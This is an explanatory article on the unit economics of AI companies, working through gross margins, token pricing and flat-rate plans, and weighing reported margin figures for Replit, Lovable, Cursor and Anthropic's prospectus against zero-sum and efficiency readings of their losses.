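# AI startups that lose money on what they sell: unit economics, and the zero-sum and efficiency readings of the losses

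## What gross margin means for an AI product

Many companies that sell AI products have spent more on running them than their customers paid to use them. This is rare in software. A company that sells payroll tools, for example, spends most of its money on building the program and finding buyers, and fairly little on serving each buyer. An AI product costs money each time somebody uses it, so a company can lose money even on a satisfied customer who pays on time. Unit economics is the study of what a company earns and spends on one customer or one sale.

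A model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains its own large AI models and sells access to them. An application company sells a product, such as a coding assistant, that runs largely on models it pays other companies to use. The price a model company charges is therefore part of the application company's costs.

### Tokens and inference

Prices and costs are both measured per token. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, define a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. A customer's question enters the model as input tokens, and the answer comes back as output tokens. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* describes inference as the computing that lets models answer questions.

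Suppliers often charge different prices for input and output. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *AI and Cloud Costs* (Patadia, 2026). Software work uses millions of tokens quickly. Patadia, a startup founder, spent $54 in one afternoon having the model fix type errors in 50 code files.

### From revenue to profit or loss

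An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in a fixed order. The SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a guide by staff of the US securities regulator, uses the example of a small business with revenue of $835,000. Its cost of goods sold, the direct expense of producing what it sold, is $250,000, which leaves a gross profit of $585,000. Software companies tend to call this cost "cost of revenue". Operating expenses, the overheads of running the business, are another $210,000, which leaves an operating profit of $375,000. After interest and tax, net income is $291,000.

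Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 585,000 divided by 835,000, or 70 percent. For an AI product, the cost of revenue includes hosting, customer support and inference, whether the company runs the model on its own machines or buys tokens from a supplier. Research, marketing and office rent are normally counted separately, as operating expenses. A company makes an operating loss when its gross profit does not cover those expenses. If gross profit is negative, the company loses money even before paying for them. It is debatable which costs an AI company should include in the cost of revenue, and the choice can change the margin considerably.

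None of these figures measures cash burn, the money a company uses up over a period beyond what its business brings in. Analysts often assess it using free cash flow, which the investment firm Meritech (2026) defines as cash flow from operations minus capital expenditures and capitalized software costs. A company with negative free cash flow is burning cash. Axios reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was projected to burn $14 billion that year, up from $8–9 billion in 2025.

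Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was so far from its operating result and cash flow that, on its own, it would give a badly wrong idea of how the business was doing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a net loss of $80 billion. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans from investors that later turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed those investors became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. By Strauss and O'Reilly's figures, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the first quarter and an operating profit of $974 million in the second, for a loss of about $0.7 billion over the six months. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash and capital spending took $482 million, so free cash flow was positive by about $3.45 billion.

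Startups seldom publish full accounts. They more often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion in a month. Meritech instead multiplies a quarter's revenue by four. By that method, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of $68 billion, yet its revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of that year and $4.6 billion for all of 2025. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue in any full year so far. It also leaves out costs, so a company that loses money on every sale can still have a high run rate.

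### Why ordinary software keeps most of its revenue

A software company can write a program once and sell it many times. Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, simplifies slightly by putting the cost of distributing a product to a million users at roughly the cost of distributing it to one. Software companies do pay for hosting, bandwidth, payment fees and support, but these costs are small relative to the price. At a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent, a $20 subscription leaves $15 or $16 for research, marketing and profit.

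Measured margins are close to that range, though they vary somewhat depending on which companies an analyst includes. Hernandez (2025), in *Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide*, found a median gross margin of nearly 77 percent for 2025 among 102 listed companies that sell business software over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS). NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026) gives 71.7 percent for system and application software, about twice the 34.4 percent for all US companies outside finance.

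An AI product differs from ordinary software because every request adds a serving cost. *Why AI Margins Matter More Than You Think* (2025), from the venture firm Mayfield, says that each new active customer adds proportionally to the infrastructure bill. Customers who use the product all day, whom a software company likes best, may be the ones an AI company can least afford. Mayfield also mentions AI companies with persistent gross margins of 20 to 30 percent, whereas early-stage investors typically expect 80 percent or more.

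AI does not appear to have lowered software margins in general so far. Aleph's *What's a good SaaS gross margin?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 342 software and AI companies, gives a 2025 median of 80 percent on software revenue, and that median stayed between 79 and 81 percent over four years of data. Companies that charged purely by usage had a median of 62 percent, which Aleph attributes to higher infrastructure and computing costs. The survey does not yet separate products built on AI from the start, however. Because most of the companies are conventional software firms, the overall median could hold steady even while a minority of AI startups lose money on each sale, so it is weak evidence about those startups.

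### The warning of 2020

In February 2020, well before ChatGPT existed, *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020) reported that AI companies often had gross margins of 50 to 60 percent, against 60 to 80 percent or more for comparable software companies. Casado and Bornstein, both then at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), placed AI companies between software companies and services businesses such as consultancies, whose gross margins they put at 30 to 50 percent.

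Casado and Bornstein attributed the lower margins to cloud computing and human labour. AI companies often spent 25 percent or more of revenue on cloud computing, because inference takes far more arithmetic than tasks like reading from a database. Many also spent up to 10 to 15 percent of revenue on cleaning and labelling data, and some kept people on hand for cases the model could not handle. Cutting one cost tended to raise the other, since either a machine or a person had to handle each input. In a few extreme cases, startups had found it cheaper to process data by hand than to run the trained model. Casado and Bornstein expected these costs to improve but not to vanish, and they advised founders to plan for lower margins and to track their real variable costs instead of letting them "hide in R&D".

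The evidence was thin. The AI margins came from several interviews with founders, and the essay itself calls the pattern anecdotal. On the other hand, the firm had invested in AI and said it would invest more, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. AI businesses have also changed since then. A startup in 2020 might train a separate model for each customer, whereas an application company now typically buys tokens from a model that thousands of other firms share. Andreessen Horowitz's later *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* holds that generative AI companies look very different from the older ones. Even in the 2020 essay, the warning was about thinner profits on each sale, a much milder problem than selling below cost. A company with a 50 percent margin still keeps half of what it charges.

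### A $20 plan, worked through

Suppose an application company sells a flat-rate plan, one whose price does not depend on use, for $20 a month. Hosting, payment fees and support cost it $2 per customer. It buys tokens at $3 per million. If a customer uses *m* million tokens in a month, the gross margin on that customer is

(20 − 2 − 3*m*) / 20.

Each further million tokens costs $3, or 15 percent of the price, so the margin drops by 15 percentage points every time.

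| Tokens in the month | Token cost | Other serving costs | Left from $20 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3 | $2 | $15 | 75% |
| 4 million | $12 | $2 | $6 | 30% |
| 6 million | $18 | $2 | $0 | 0% |
| 8 million | $24 | $2 | −$6 | −30% |

To earn an ordinary software margin, the company needs customers who use about a million tokens a month or fewer. It only breaks even on serving costs when a customer uses 6 million. At 8 million, the customer costs $26 to serve and brings in $20, so investors or another part of the business must subsidize that customer by $6.

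The single price of $3 is a simplification. At the GPT-5.5 prices above, a customer whose tokens were 90% input and 10% output would cost an average of $7.50 per million tokens, and the plan would break even at 2.4 million tokens instead of 6 million. A product that writes long answers breaks even at fewer tokens than one that reads long documents and replies briefly. In a real plan, light and heavy users also pay the same price, so the overall margin depends on their average use.

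### What more customers can and cannot fix

Young software companies usually try to grow out of their losses, and they often succeed. In Aleph's survey, the median software margin was 72 percent for companies with less than $5 million of annual recurring revenue and 86 percent for those with $50 to $100 million. Larger companies spread infrastructure costs over more customers and automate more of the work.

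In the $20 plan, scale can reduce only the $2 per customer that goes to hosting and support. Even if that fell to almost nothing, a customer who uses 8 million tokens would still run up a $24 token bill against a $20 price. If the price and the full $26 cost per customer stay the same, the company loses $6,000 a month on a thousand such customers and $600,000 on a hundred thousand, a margin of minus 30 percent in both cases.

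A company with a positive gross margin can also report large losses, but growth affects them differently than it does when the margin is negative. Suppose the company in the example spends $300,000 a month on research and marketing, however many customers it has. The table shows its monthly operating result if each customer uses 4 million tokens and if each uses 8 million.

| Customers | Result at 4 million tokens each | Result at 8 million tokens each |
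|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −$240,000 | −$360,000 |
| 50,000 | $0 | −$600,000 |
| 100,000 | +$300,000 | −$900,000 |

With 10,000 customers, the two versions look similar enough that a reader couldn't tell them apart from a headline giving only the total loss. If each customer uses 4 million tokens, each contributes $6 towards the $300,000, so the company needs 50,000 customers to break even. At 8 million tokens per customer, the company can't break even by growing, because each new customer adds $6 to the loss.

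Some industries have healthy gross margins and still make net losses. In NYU Stern's January 2026 data, US biotechnology companies had a gross margin of 60.8 percent, but they spent 42.9 percent of sales on research and 30.3 percent on selling and administration, and made a net loss of 5 percent of sales. Internet software companies had a gross margin of 62.6 percent and a net loss of just under 1 percent of sales. Such companies can shrink their losses by growing sales faster than overheads or by cutting research. A company with a negative gross margin has to change its price, the amount each customer uses, or the cost of each token.

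### Two readings of the same loss

How one interprets the $6 loss depends partly on whether one expects those terms to change. On the zero-sum reading, one party's gain from an AI sale is another's loss. The customer pays $20 for a service that costs $26 to provide, the model company collects $24, and the application company's investors cover the shortfall. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) gives a conditional version of this view. If an application is effective enough that its company can charge users more, the company passes rising computing costs on to them. If it is not, the application company, its model supplier and the firms that rent out the chips "fight over a fixed pool" of profit.

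On the efficiency reading, AI creates more value than it costs, and falling costs will turn today's losses into profit. If the token price in the example halved to $1.50, the customer who uses 8 million tokens would cost $14 to serve, and the margin would rise from minus 30 percent to plus 30 percent at the same plan price. *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche*, written by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5, argues similarly that low margins at one moment do not show that a business is unsustainable. It cites a fall in inference costs by a factor of between 10 and more than 100 over 18 months. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the companies the piece defends, and the piece concedes that tying cheaper inference directly to better application margins is "too simplistic".

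## Finding which customers and products lose money

Light and heavy users of a flat-rate plan pay the same price but cost different amounts to serve, so a company's overall margin may differ greatly from what it earns on any one subscriber. Finding the source of a loss requires splitting the margin by customer, plan or product. A company can do this from its own billing records, but outsiders can usually do it only roughly.

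### One hundred subscribers

Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month for an AI product. Ninety of them use it lightly and cost $5 each to serve, while the other ten run it all day and cost $200 each.

| Group | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light users | $1,800 | $450 | $1,350 | 75% |
| 10 heavy users | $200 | $2,000 | −$1,800 | −900% |
| All 100 | $2,000 | $2,450 | −$450 | −22.5% |

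The company earns a normal software margin on the typical customer but makes a gross loss overall. Ten percent of customers account for 82 percent of the cost.

The overall margin is the average of the group margins, weighted by each group's share of revenue:

(0.9 × 75%) + (0.1 × −900%) = 67.5% − 90% = −22.5%.

The minus 22.5 percent alone doesn't distinguish this company from one whose 100 subscribers each cost $24.50. That second company loses money on every subscriber, while the company in the table makes money on 90 and loses it on ten.

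If the company capped the cost of each heavy user at $50 a month, the ten would cost $500 instead of $2,000, and the overall margin would rise to 52.5 percent. The company would still lose $30 on each heavy user, but its profit on the light users would easily cover that. This assumes that nobody leaves. If all ten heavy users quit, the company would earn $1,350 a month from the remaining 90 users, compared with $1,050 from all 100 under the cap. On these numbers, it would be better off without the heavy users unless they bring in other customers.

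The overall margin is also unstable, because a few users changing their habits can turn a profit into a loss even if prices stay the same. Each light user who becomes a heavy one adds $195 of cost and lowers the margin by almost 10 percentage points. With seven heavy users in the hundred, the margin is about 7 percent, and with eight it is minus 3 percent.

Sometimes a company loses money on ordinary customers too. SaaStr, a publication for software founders, repeats reports that in early 2023 Microsoft lost about $20 a month on the average user of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Microsoft charged $10 a month, so the average user cost it about $30, and the heaviest users cost up to $80. For the other users to have cost no more than $10 each on average, nearly 30 percent of users would have had to cost the full $80. If the reports were right, limiting a few heavy users would not have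 made the plan profitable.

### Splitting by plan and by product

A more expensive plan can have a worse margin than a cheap one. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, charges individuals $20 a month for its Pro plan and $200 for Ultra, which offers 20 times the usage, according to Sacra's *Cursor*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies. If a full Pro allowance cost Cursor $10 to serve, a Pro subscriber who used all of it would leave a 50 percent margin, while an Ultra subscriber who did the same would cost $200 and leave no margin. Ultra subscribers presumably pay more because they ran into the limits of the smaller plan, so they are also more likely to use what they bought.

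Finding which products lose money is harder because one payment often covers several things. Token bills are fairly easy to assign, since each request comes from a known account and feature. Hosting, support and the subscription fee have to be divided by some rule, and the choice of rule can determine which products appear to lose money. Replit, for example, sells an AI agent that builds apps from written instructions, and it hosts the finished apps. SaaStr puts the cost of hosting an average customer's site at about $4 a month and concludes that hosting earns a margin of 80 percent or more. That appears to compare the $4 with the whole subscription fee of $20 to $25. But the subscription also includes $25 of usage credits, which customers can spend on the agent. If only $10 of the fee paid for hosting, the hosting margin would be 60 percent.

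Free users raise a similar problem. In The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026), Palazzolo and Weinberg report that some startups, including Cursor, count part of their inference spending as marketing. Suppose the company in the example, after capping its heavy users, also has 200 free users who cost it $2 each. It has $650 left after paying for them, however it classifies the $400, but its gross margin is 32.5 percent if it counts that money as cost of revenue and 52.5 percent if it counts it as marketing.

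A startup can arguably count the cost of free trials as advertising, because their purpose is to find paying customers. That argument is much weaker for the inference that paying customers use. Cursor had more than two million users in April 2026, and over a million of them paid, according to The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). How it accounts for free users could therefore affect its margin a good deal. Anyone comparing two startups' margins needs to know whether both include the cost of serving free users.

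### What surveys have found

*The State of AI 2025* (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, is the source of the most widely repeated figures for AI startups. It covers 20 fast-growing AI startups from Bessemer's portfolio and elsewhere, and divides them into two groups. The ten "Supernovas" reached an average of about $40 million of annual recurring revenue in their first year of sales, with gross margins of about 25 percent. The "Shooting Stars" reached about $3 million in their first year, with margins of about 60 percent.

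An average over ten companies can be as misleading as an average over 100 subscribers. The firm's slides for *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025) include a footnote that Supernova margins "are often negative". If the 25 percent is a simple average and four of the ten companies had margins of minus 20 percent, the other six must have averaged 55 percent, close to the Shooting Stars. Then hardly any company would have a margin near 25 percent.

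The fast-growing Supernovas also needed far fewer employees for their revenue, with $1.13 million of recurring revenue per employee compared with $164,000 at the steadier Shooting Stars. Multiplying by the average margins gives a gross profit of roughly $280,000 per employee for the Supernovas and $98,000 for the Shooting Stars. So a typical Supernova could have the lower gross margin and still be better able to pay its staff. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and Supernovas with negative margins have no gross profit to pay staff from.

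A larger and more recent survey gives higher margins. The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) puts the average gross margin on AI products at 45 percent in 2025 and projects 53 percent for 2026 and 59 percent for 2027. According to SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), ICONIQ surveyed roughly 305 executives at software companies that build AI products, in the second quarter of 2026. SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI* (2026) describes the previous edition's sample, which ranged from companies with under $5 million of recurring revenue to companies with over $1 billion. Some had hardly grown, and 85 percent had headquarters in North America. ICONIQ's respondents are therefore a much more ordinary group than Bessemer's 20, though they include companies in which ICONIQ has invested.

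ICONIQ also found that AI products brought in 32 percent of these companies' revenue in 2025, and it projects 42 percent for 2026 and about 53 percent for 2027. The table shows how the better AI margins would affect a whole company at these shares, assuming that all other revenue earns an 80 percent margin, the median for software in Aleph's survey.

| Year | AI share of revenue | Margin on AI products | Margin on the rest (assumed) | Company margin |
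|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32% | 45% | 80% | 69% |
| 2026 | 42% | 53% | 80% | 69% |
| 2027 | 53% | 59% | 80% | 69% |

The AI products' margin improves by 14 points, but the company's margin doesn't change because a larger share of its revenue now comes from the less profitable product. An investor who watched only the company's margin would miss the improvement. A company's margin can also rise while each product's margin stays the same, if the most profitable product brings in a larger share of revenue.

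### Replit and Lovable

Replit's margin ranged from minus 14 to plus 36 percent during 2025, according to The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* (2025). Annualized revenue grew from $2 million in August 2024, shortly before Replit launched its new coding agent, to $144 million in July 2025, according to a person close to the company. These are leaked figures. The cost of the models behind the agent rose along with revenue.

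Sacra's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* puts Replit's margin at minus 14 percent in April 2025 and 23 percent in July. Sacra attributes the improvement to a shift in revenue from low-margin inference to higher-margin hosting and related services. Sacra's *Replit Margin Volatility from LLMs* explains the swings in general the same way. The margin falls when customers build a lot and run up model bills, and it recovers as more of the revenue comes from finished apps and large customers.

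But such a shift is unlikely to explain the whole recovery. If hosting earned 80 percent and the agent lost 40 percent, hosting would have had to grow from about 22 percent of revenue to about 52 percent in three months. Changes in prices or model costs probably also contributed. At some point Replit replaced its flat price of 25 cents per coding task with one that rises with the work involved.

Later figures for Replit are difficult to reconcile:

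- SaaStr has the margin reaching 36 percent by late 2025. The Information had already printed 36 percent as the top of its range when July was its latest month of revenue, so the peak probably came earlier.
- Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in TechCrunch's *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal*, an interview from spring 2026, that the company had been "gross margin positive for over a year". This is the only company statement among these figures. It fits Sacra's minus 14 percent for April 2025 only if Replit turned positive almost immediately afterwards.
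- Asplund (2026), in *Replit passes $500M/year*, a Sacra update from May, mentions "~85% gross margin" in a sentence about Replit's move towards large companies. The phrase seems to describe software businesses in general, and it would be a mistake to read it as Replit's measured result.

According to a second-hand account from Olostep, a software vendor, Masad claims that Replit earns a margin above 80 percent on enterprise accounts, compared with about 23 percent for the company as a whole in mid-2025. If he is right, Replit's margin on its other customers must have been below 23 percent and may have been negative. For example, if enterprise accounts brought in a quarter of revenue at an 80 percent margin, the margin on the rest would have been about 4 percent.

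Less is known about Lovable, which sells a similar tool for building apps. Sacra's *Replit's Usage-Driven Cost Model* gives Lovable's margin as 35 percent and Replit's as 23 percent. Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* repeats both numbers. In it, an interviewer attributes Replit's figure to The Information and dates it to the first half of 2023, presumably meaning 2025. Since both pages come from Sacra, they count as one piece of evidence, and the 35 percent is best treated as an estimate.

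Sacra attributes the gap between the companies partly to Replit also paying for the workspace, databases and hosting that surround its agent. Hosting could still improve Replit's margin, because it adds cost when it is included in a customer's plan but adds profit when a customer with a running app pays extra for it. Sacra's *Replit's Shift to Cloud Platforms* describes Lovable adding its own cloud hosting, which suggests that Lovable also expects the extra revenue to outweigh the cost.

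### Cursor

Cursor's losses have received more attention than those of any other application company, but nearly all of the figures come from unnamed people. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the company's overall gross margin was negative and changed from week to week. The largest losses came from some individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily. Margins on business customers were much better because they paid partly per user and partly by consumption, so a heavy user brought in more revenue as well as more cost.

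For about the same time, SaaStr cites an investment firm's estimate that Cursor was spending $650 million a year on models against revenue of $500 million. That is a margin of minus 30 percent, or a gross loss of $12.5 million a month before salaries. Dotan's source, however, put Cursor's cash burn in single digits, presumably millions of dollars a month. Customers who paid for a year in advance could explain some of the difference, since their cash arrives before it counts as revenue. The firm's estimate may well have been too pessimistic, too. SaaStr's article also cites a projection in which Cursor's margin rises from 74 percent to 85 percent by 2027, so outside analysts' estimates of Cursor's margin differed by about 100 percentage points.

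The Information gives the most precise figure for Cursor's gross margin, minus 23 percent in the quarter ending in January 2026. Sacra puts Cursor's annualized revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, the gross loss for the quarter would be about $69 million. The Information added that the margin had only recently turned positive. TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation* (April 2026) also reported a slight gross profit, which its sources credited to Cursor's own Composer model and cheaper outside models.

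TechCrunch also reported that Cursor made a gross profit on large enterprises but still lost money on individual developers. TechCrunch had only one source for this, and Cursor declined to comment. Sacra's profile gives the same split, but apparently from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Dotan's account from the previous summer lends the claim some support.

Neither TechCrunch nor Dotan gave a profit margin for each group, but the overall figures limit what the margins could be. Large corporate buyers brought in about 60 percent of revenue. If the company roughly broke even, its profit on them must have been about equal to its loss on the other 40 percent, so it lost about one and a half times as much per dollar of revenue on the other customers as it made on the corporate buyers. For instance, if it made 30 cents per dollar on corporate buyers, it lost about 45 cents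 per dollar on the rest.

With those two invented margins, Cursor's overall margin could have risen from minus 22.5 percent to zero without any customer becoming cheaper to serve, if large companies had grown from 30 percent of its revenue to 60 percent. Sacra describes a significant shift towards corporate buyers, so some of the improvement that TechCrunch's sources credit to cheaper models may have come from the change in customers. Cheaper models help with every customer, whereas a shift towards corporate buyers leaves each individual's account losing as much as before.

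According to Sacra, Cursor often wins company-wide contracts after individual developers recommend the product at work. Part of the loss on a $20 individual plan might therefore be a cost of finding enterprise customers. To test this, Cursor would have to track how many heavy individual users led to a contract and how much those contracts earned.

In June 2026, after the two reports of a positive margin, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (Asplund, 2026) put Cursor's margin at about minus 20 percent. Asplund may have been rounding the January figure, or the number could include inference that Cursor books as marketing. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell which now. Cursor announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase (Cursor, 2026), and SpaceX's AI revenue combines Cursor with computing leases and other businesses, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*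 (Gerut, 2026).

| Company | Period | Gross margin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 2025 | −14% to 36% | Leak, The Information |
| Replit | April and July 2025 | −14%, then 23% | Research firm's figures, Sacra |
| Replit | Spring 2026 | Positive, no figure | Company statement, TechCrunch |
| Lovable | Around 2025 | 35% | Estimate, Sacra |
| Cursor | Mid-2025 | −30% | Investment firm's estimate, SaaStr |
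| Cursor | August 2025 | Negative, no figure | Leak, Dotan |
| Cursor | Quarter ending January 2026 | −23% | Leak, The Information |
| Cursor | April 2026 | Slightly positive | Leak, TechCrunch |
| Cursor | June 2026 | About −20% | Research firm's estimate, Asplund |

### Why the best-known startups are a poor sample

All three companies sell tools for writing software, which uses unusually many tokens. They are also famous largely because they grew fast, and selling below cost is one way to do that. Bessemer also chose its 20 startups for their growth, and Cursor was one of them, so the survey overlaps with the press reports about Cursor.

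Studying only fast-growing startups can greatly overstate how many sell below cost. Suppose 20 of 100 AI startups sell below cost. Low prices attract buyers, so 10 of those 20 grow very fast, compared with 8 of the other 80. A journalist or investor who studied only the 18 fast growers would find that 56 percent of them sell below cost, when the true share among all 100 startups is 20 percent.

Other biases make the figures look better than they should. A survey of current executives leaves out startups that ran out of money, and Bessemer looked for companies it considered durable. Companies also choose what to announce. Masad mentioned Replit's positive margin while contrasting it with Cursor's minus 23 percent. TechCrunch's sources described Cursor's slight profit while the company was trying to raise at least $2 billion, and people close to a fundraising often have a reason to want the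 margin to look healthy.

An outsider can't calculate the net effect of these biases. ICONIQ's 45 percent is probably the better guide to an ordinary company that sells AI products, because companies didn't have to be growing to take part. For a startup that charges a flat rate and whose revenue has multiplied within a year, a margin near or below zero is quite plausible, and the most useful figure to ask for is the cost of serving the tenth of its customers who use the product most.

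## Reading the model companies' accounts

Tokens are often an application company's largest cost, and the model companies that supply them set the price. If these companies sell inference at a loss, they will probably have to raise prices eventually, and startups that already lose money would lose more. If they profit from inference, they have less need to raise prices and more room to cut them. Published figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI both charge more for inference, on average, than it costs them, though the size of the margin depends on which costs each figure includes.

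### Accounting choices that change the margin

Suppose a model company takes in $100 million from customers. It spends $30 million running models for those customers, $20 million running them for free users, $40 million training new models and $20 million on everything else. Its operating loss is $10 million however it classifies these costs, but its gross margin depends on which of them it includes in the cost of revenue.

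| Included in the cost of revenue | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers | $30 million | 70% |
| Inference for paying and free users | $50 million | 50% |
| All inference, plus training | $90 million | 10% |

Companies normally treat training as research and leave it out of unit costs. A model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a million, so training resembles writing a program. The comparison is weaker if the company has to keep training new models just to keep its existing customers.

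The cost of inference for free users is harder to classify. Some startups count it as marketing, but the case for doing so is weaker once free users bring in money themselves. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some of its free users, and *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

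A model company's gross margin also depends on how it accounts for sales through other companies. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays a marketplace $100, the marketplace keeps $20, and inference costs the model company $30. The model company has $50 left however the sale is recorded. If accounting rules treat the model company as the seller, it books the full $100. Its gross margin is then 50 percent if it counts the marketplace's $20 as a cost of revenue, or 70 percent if it counts the $20 as a selling expense. If the rules treat the marketplace as the seller, the model company books only $80, and its margin is 62.5 percent.

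Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that this choice would determine whether Anthropic's reported revenue resembled the run rates it had announced. In June, before the prospectus was public, Rolfes (2026) stated in the PitchBook analysis *Anthropic* that the company books the full amount customers pay. Rolfes gives run rates of $30 billion in April, $47 billion in late May and an expected $50 billion by the end of June, which would imply roughly $10 billion to $11 billion of revenue for the quarter. Anthropic later reported $11.6 billion, which fits Rolfes's statement and gives no sign that the company deducted the marketplaces' share.

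Most of Anthropic's net loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which doesn't affect its gross margin. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million in return for a note that will convert into 1 percent of its shares. If the company's value rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, the promised shares are worth $300 million, and the company records a $200 million loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points to the corresponding gain on the investor's side, where Amazon reported $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. The company's loss is real in one sense, since its older shareholders have promised away shares that turned out to be valuable.

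### What Anthropic's 85 percent measures

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. Press reports, including Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, soon put the company's margin at 85 percent. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and its cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion. Subtracting that cost leaves 85 percent of revenue, so the reported figure appears to be a gross margin that excludes training.

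EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's total computing bill, operating loss and net loss for the same six months. Each step in the table subtracts more from the same revenue.

| Costs subtracted | Amount | Left from $16.3 billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | $13.9 billion | 85% |
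| All computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | −$0.7 billion | −4% |
| Everything, including revalued notes | $97.0 billion | −$80.7 billion | −496% |

The 45 percent is useful because it does not depend on how Anthropic divided its computing between customers, free users and training. The same chips can often do all of these jobs, so the division is partly a matter of record-keeping. Even if Anthropic had spent its whole computing budget on serving customers, its revenue would have been nearly twice that amount. These accounts are very hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic sold inference below cost overall.

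A company with a positive average margin could still lose money on one of its products, as some application companies do. Anthropic's totals nearly rule this out for broad groups of customers. Kahn attributes about $13.1 billion of the revenue to enterprises that pay by consumption and about $3.2 billion to everyone else, mostly individual subscribers. If the whole $2.4 billion of serving costs came from serving the enterprises, Anthropic's margin on them would still have been 82 percent. If it all came from serving everyone else, the margin on them would have been about 25 percent. Some individual subscribers surely cost more than they pay, because a heavy user can get tokens worth far more than the subscription. And if Anthropic counts some inference outside the cost of revenue, the margin on subscriptions could be lower than 25 percent.

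This also shows that Rolfes's estimated margin of 15 to 25 percent on high-volume customers who buy tokens directly can't apply to enterprise sales in general if it counts only serving costs. If Anthropic had earned a 25 percent margin on enterprise sales, its overall margin could not have exceeded 40 percent, even if serving all its other customers had cost nothing.

Marketplace fees could lower the 85 percent gross margin somewhat. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each cloud company. If 40 percent of sales went through marketplaces that kept 20 percent (an invented figure), the fees would come to $1.3 billion. If Anthropic booked those fees as a selling expense, moving them into the cost of revenue would reduce the gross margin to 77 percent.

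In the earlier example, a customer on the $20 plan used 8 million tokens. The startup paid $24 for the tokens and had $2 of other costs, so it lost $6. If the supplier had Anthropic's average costs, and so an 85 percent margin, it would have spent about $3.50 to serve those tokens. Counting all its computing, it would have spent about $13. Even then, the customer's $20 would cover both the supplier's computing and the startup's other costs.

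### How the margin got there

Anthropic's gross margin was much lower a year earlier, at about 12 percent in the first half of 2025. By Kahn's figures, its cost of revenue rose 135 percent between then and the first half of 2026, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the earlier period, when revenue was $1.16 billion. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Anthropic projected a margin of around 40 percent in mid-December 2025. If that projection was for the whole of 2025 and counted the same costs, the margin in the second half would have been about 49 percent.

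Total computing costs show a similar pattern. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that for each dollar Anthropic spent on computing, including training, it took in about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's serving costs fell in a year from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Cheaper inference probably accounts for part of this, but a move towards more expensive models would have a similar effect, and so would a change in what Anthropic counts as serving costs. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the prospectus reports neither how many tokens the company processed nor its revenue and cost per token. With those numbers, a reader could separate a fall in costs from a rise in prices. They compare Anthropic with oil producers, which must already report how much oil they produce, what they sell it for and what it costs to extract.

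The fall in serving costs is strong evidence for the efficiency reading in Anthropic's case. It is weaker evidence for AI companies in general, because a startup that buys Anthropic's tokens benefits only if Anthropic lowers its prices.

### An $80.7 billion loss with cash coming in

The net loss was so large despite an 85 percent margin because the notes were revalued. Revaluing them and similar contracts added $72.4 billion to the $0.7 billion operating loss, according to EconoTimes. Other non-operating items, net of interest income, account for the remaining $7.7 billion of the net loss. Over nine months, revaluation accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss, according to Strauss and O'Reilly.

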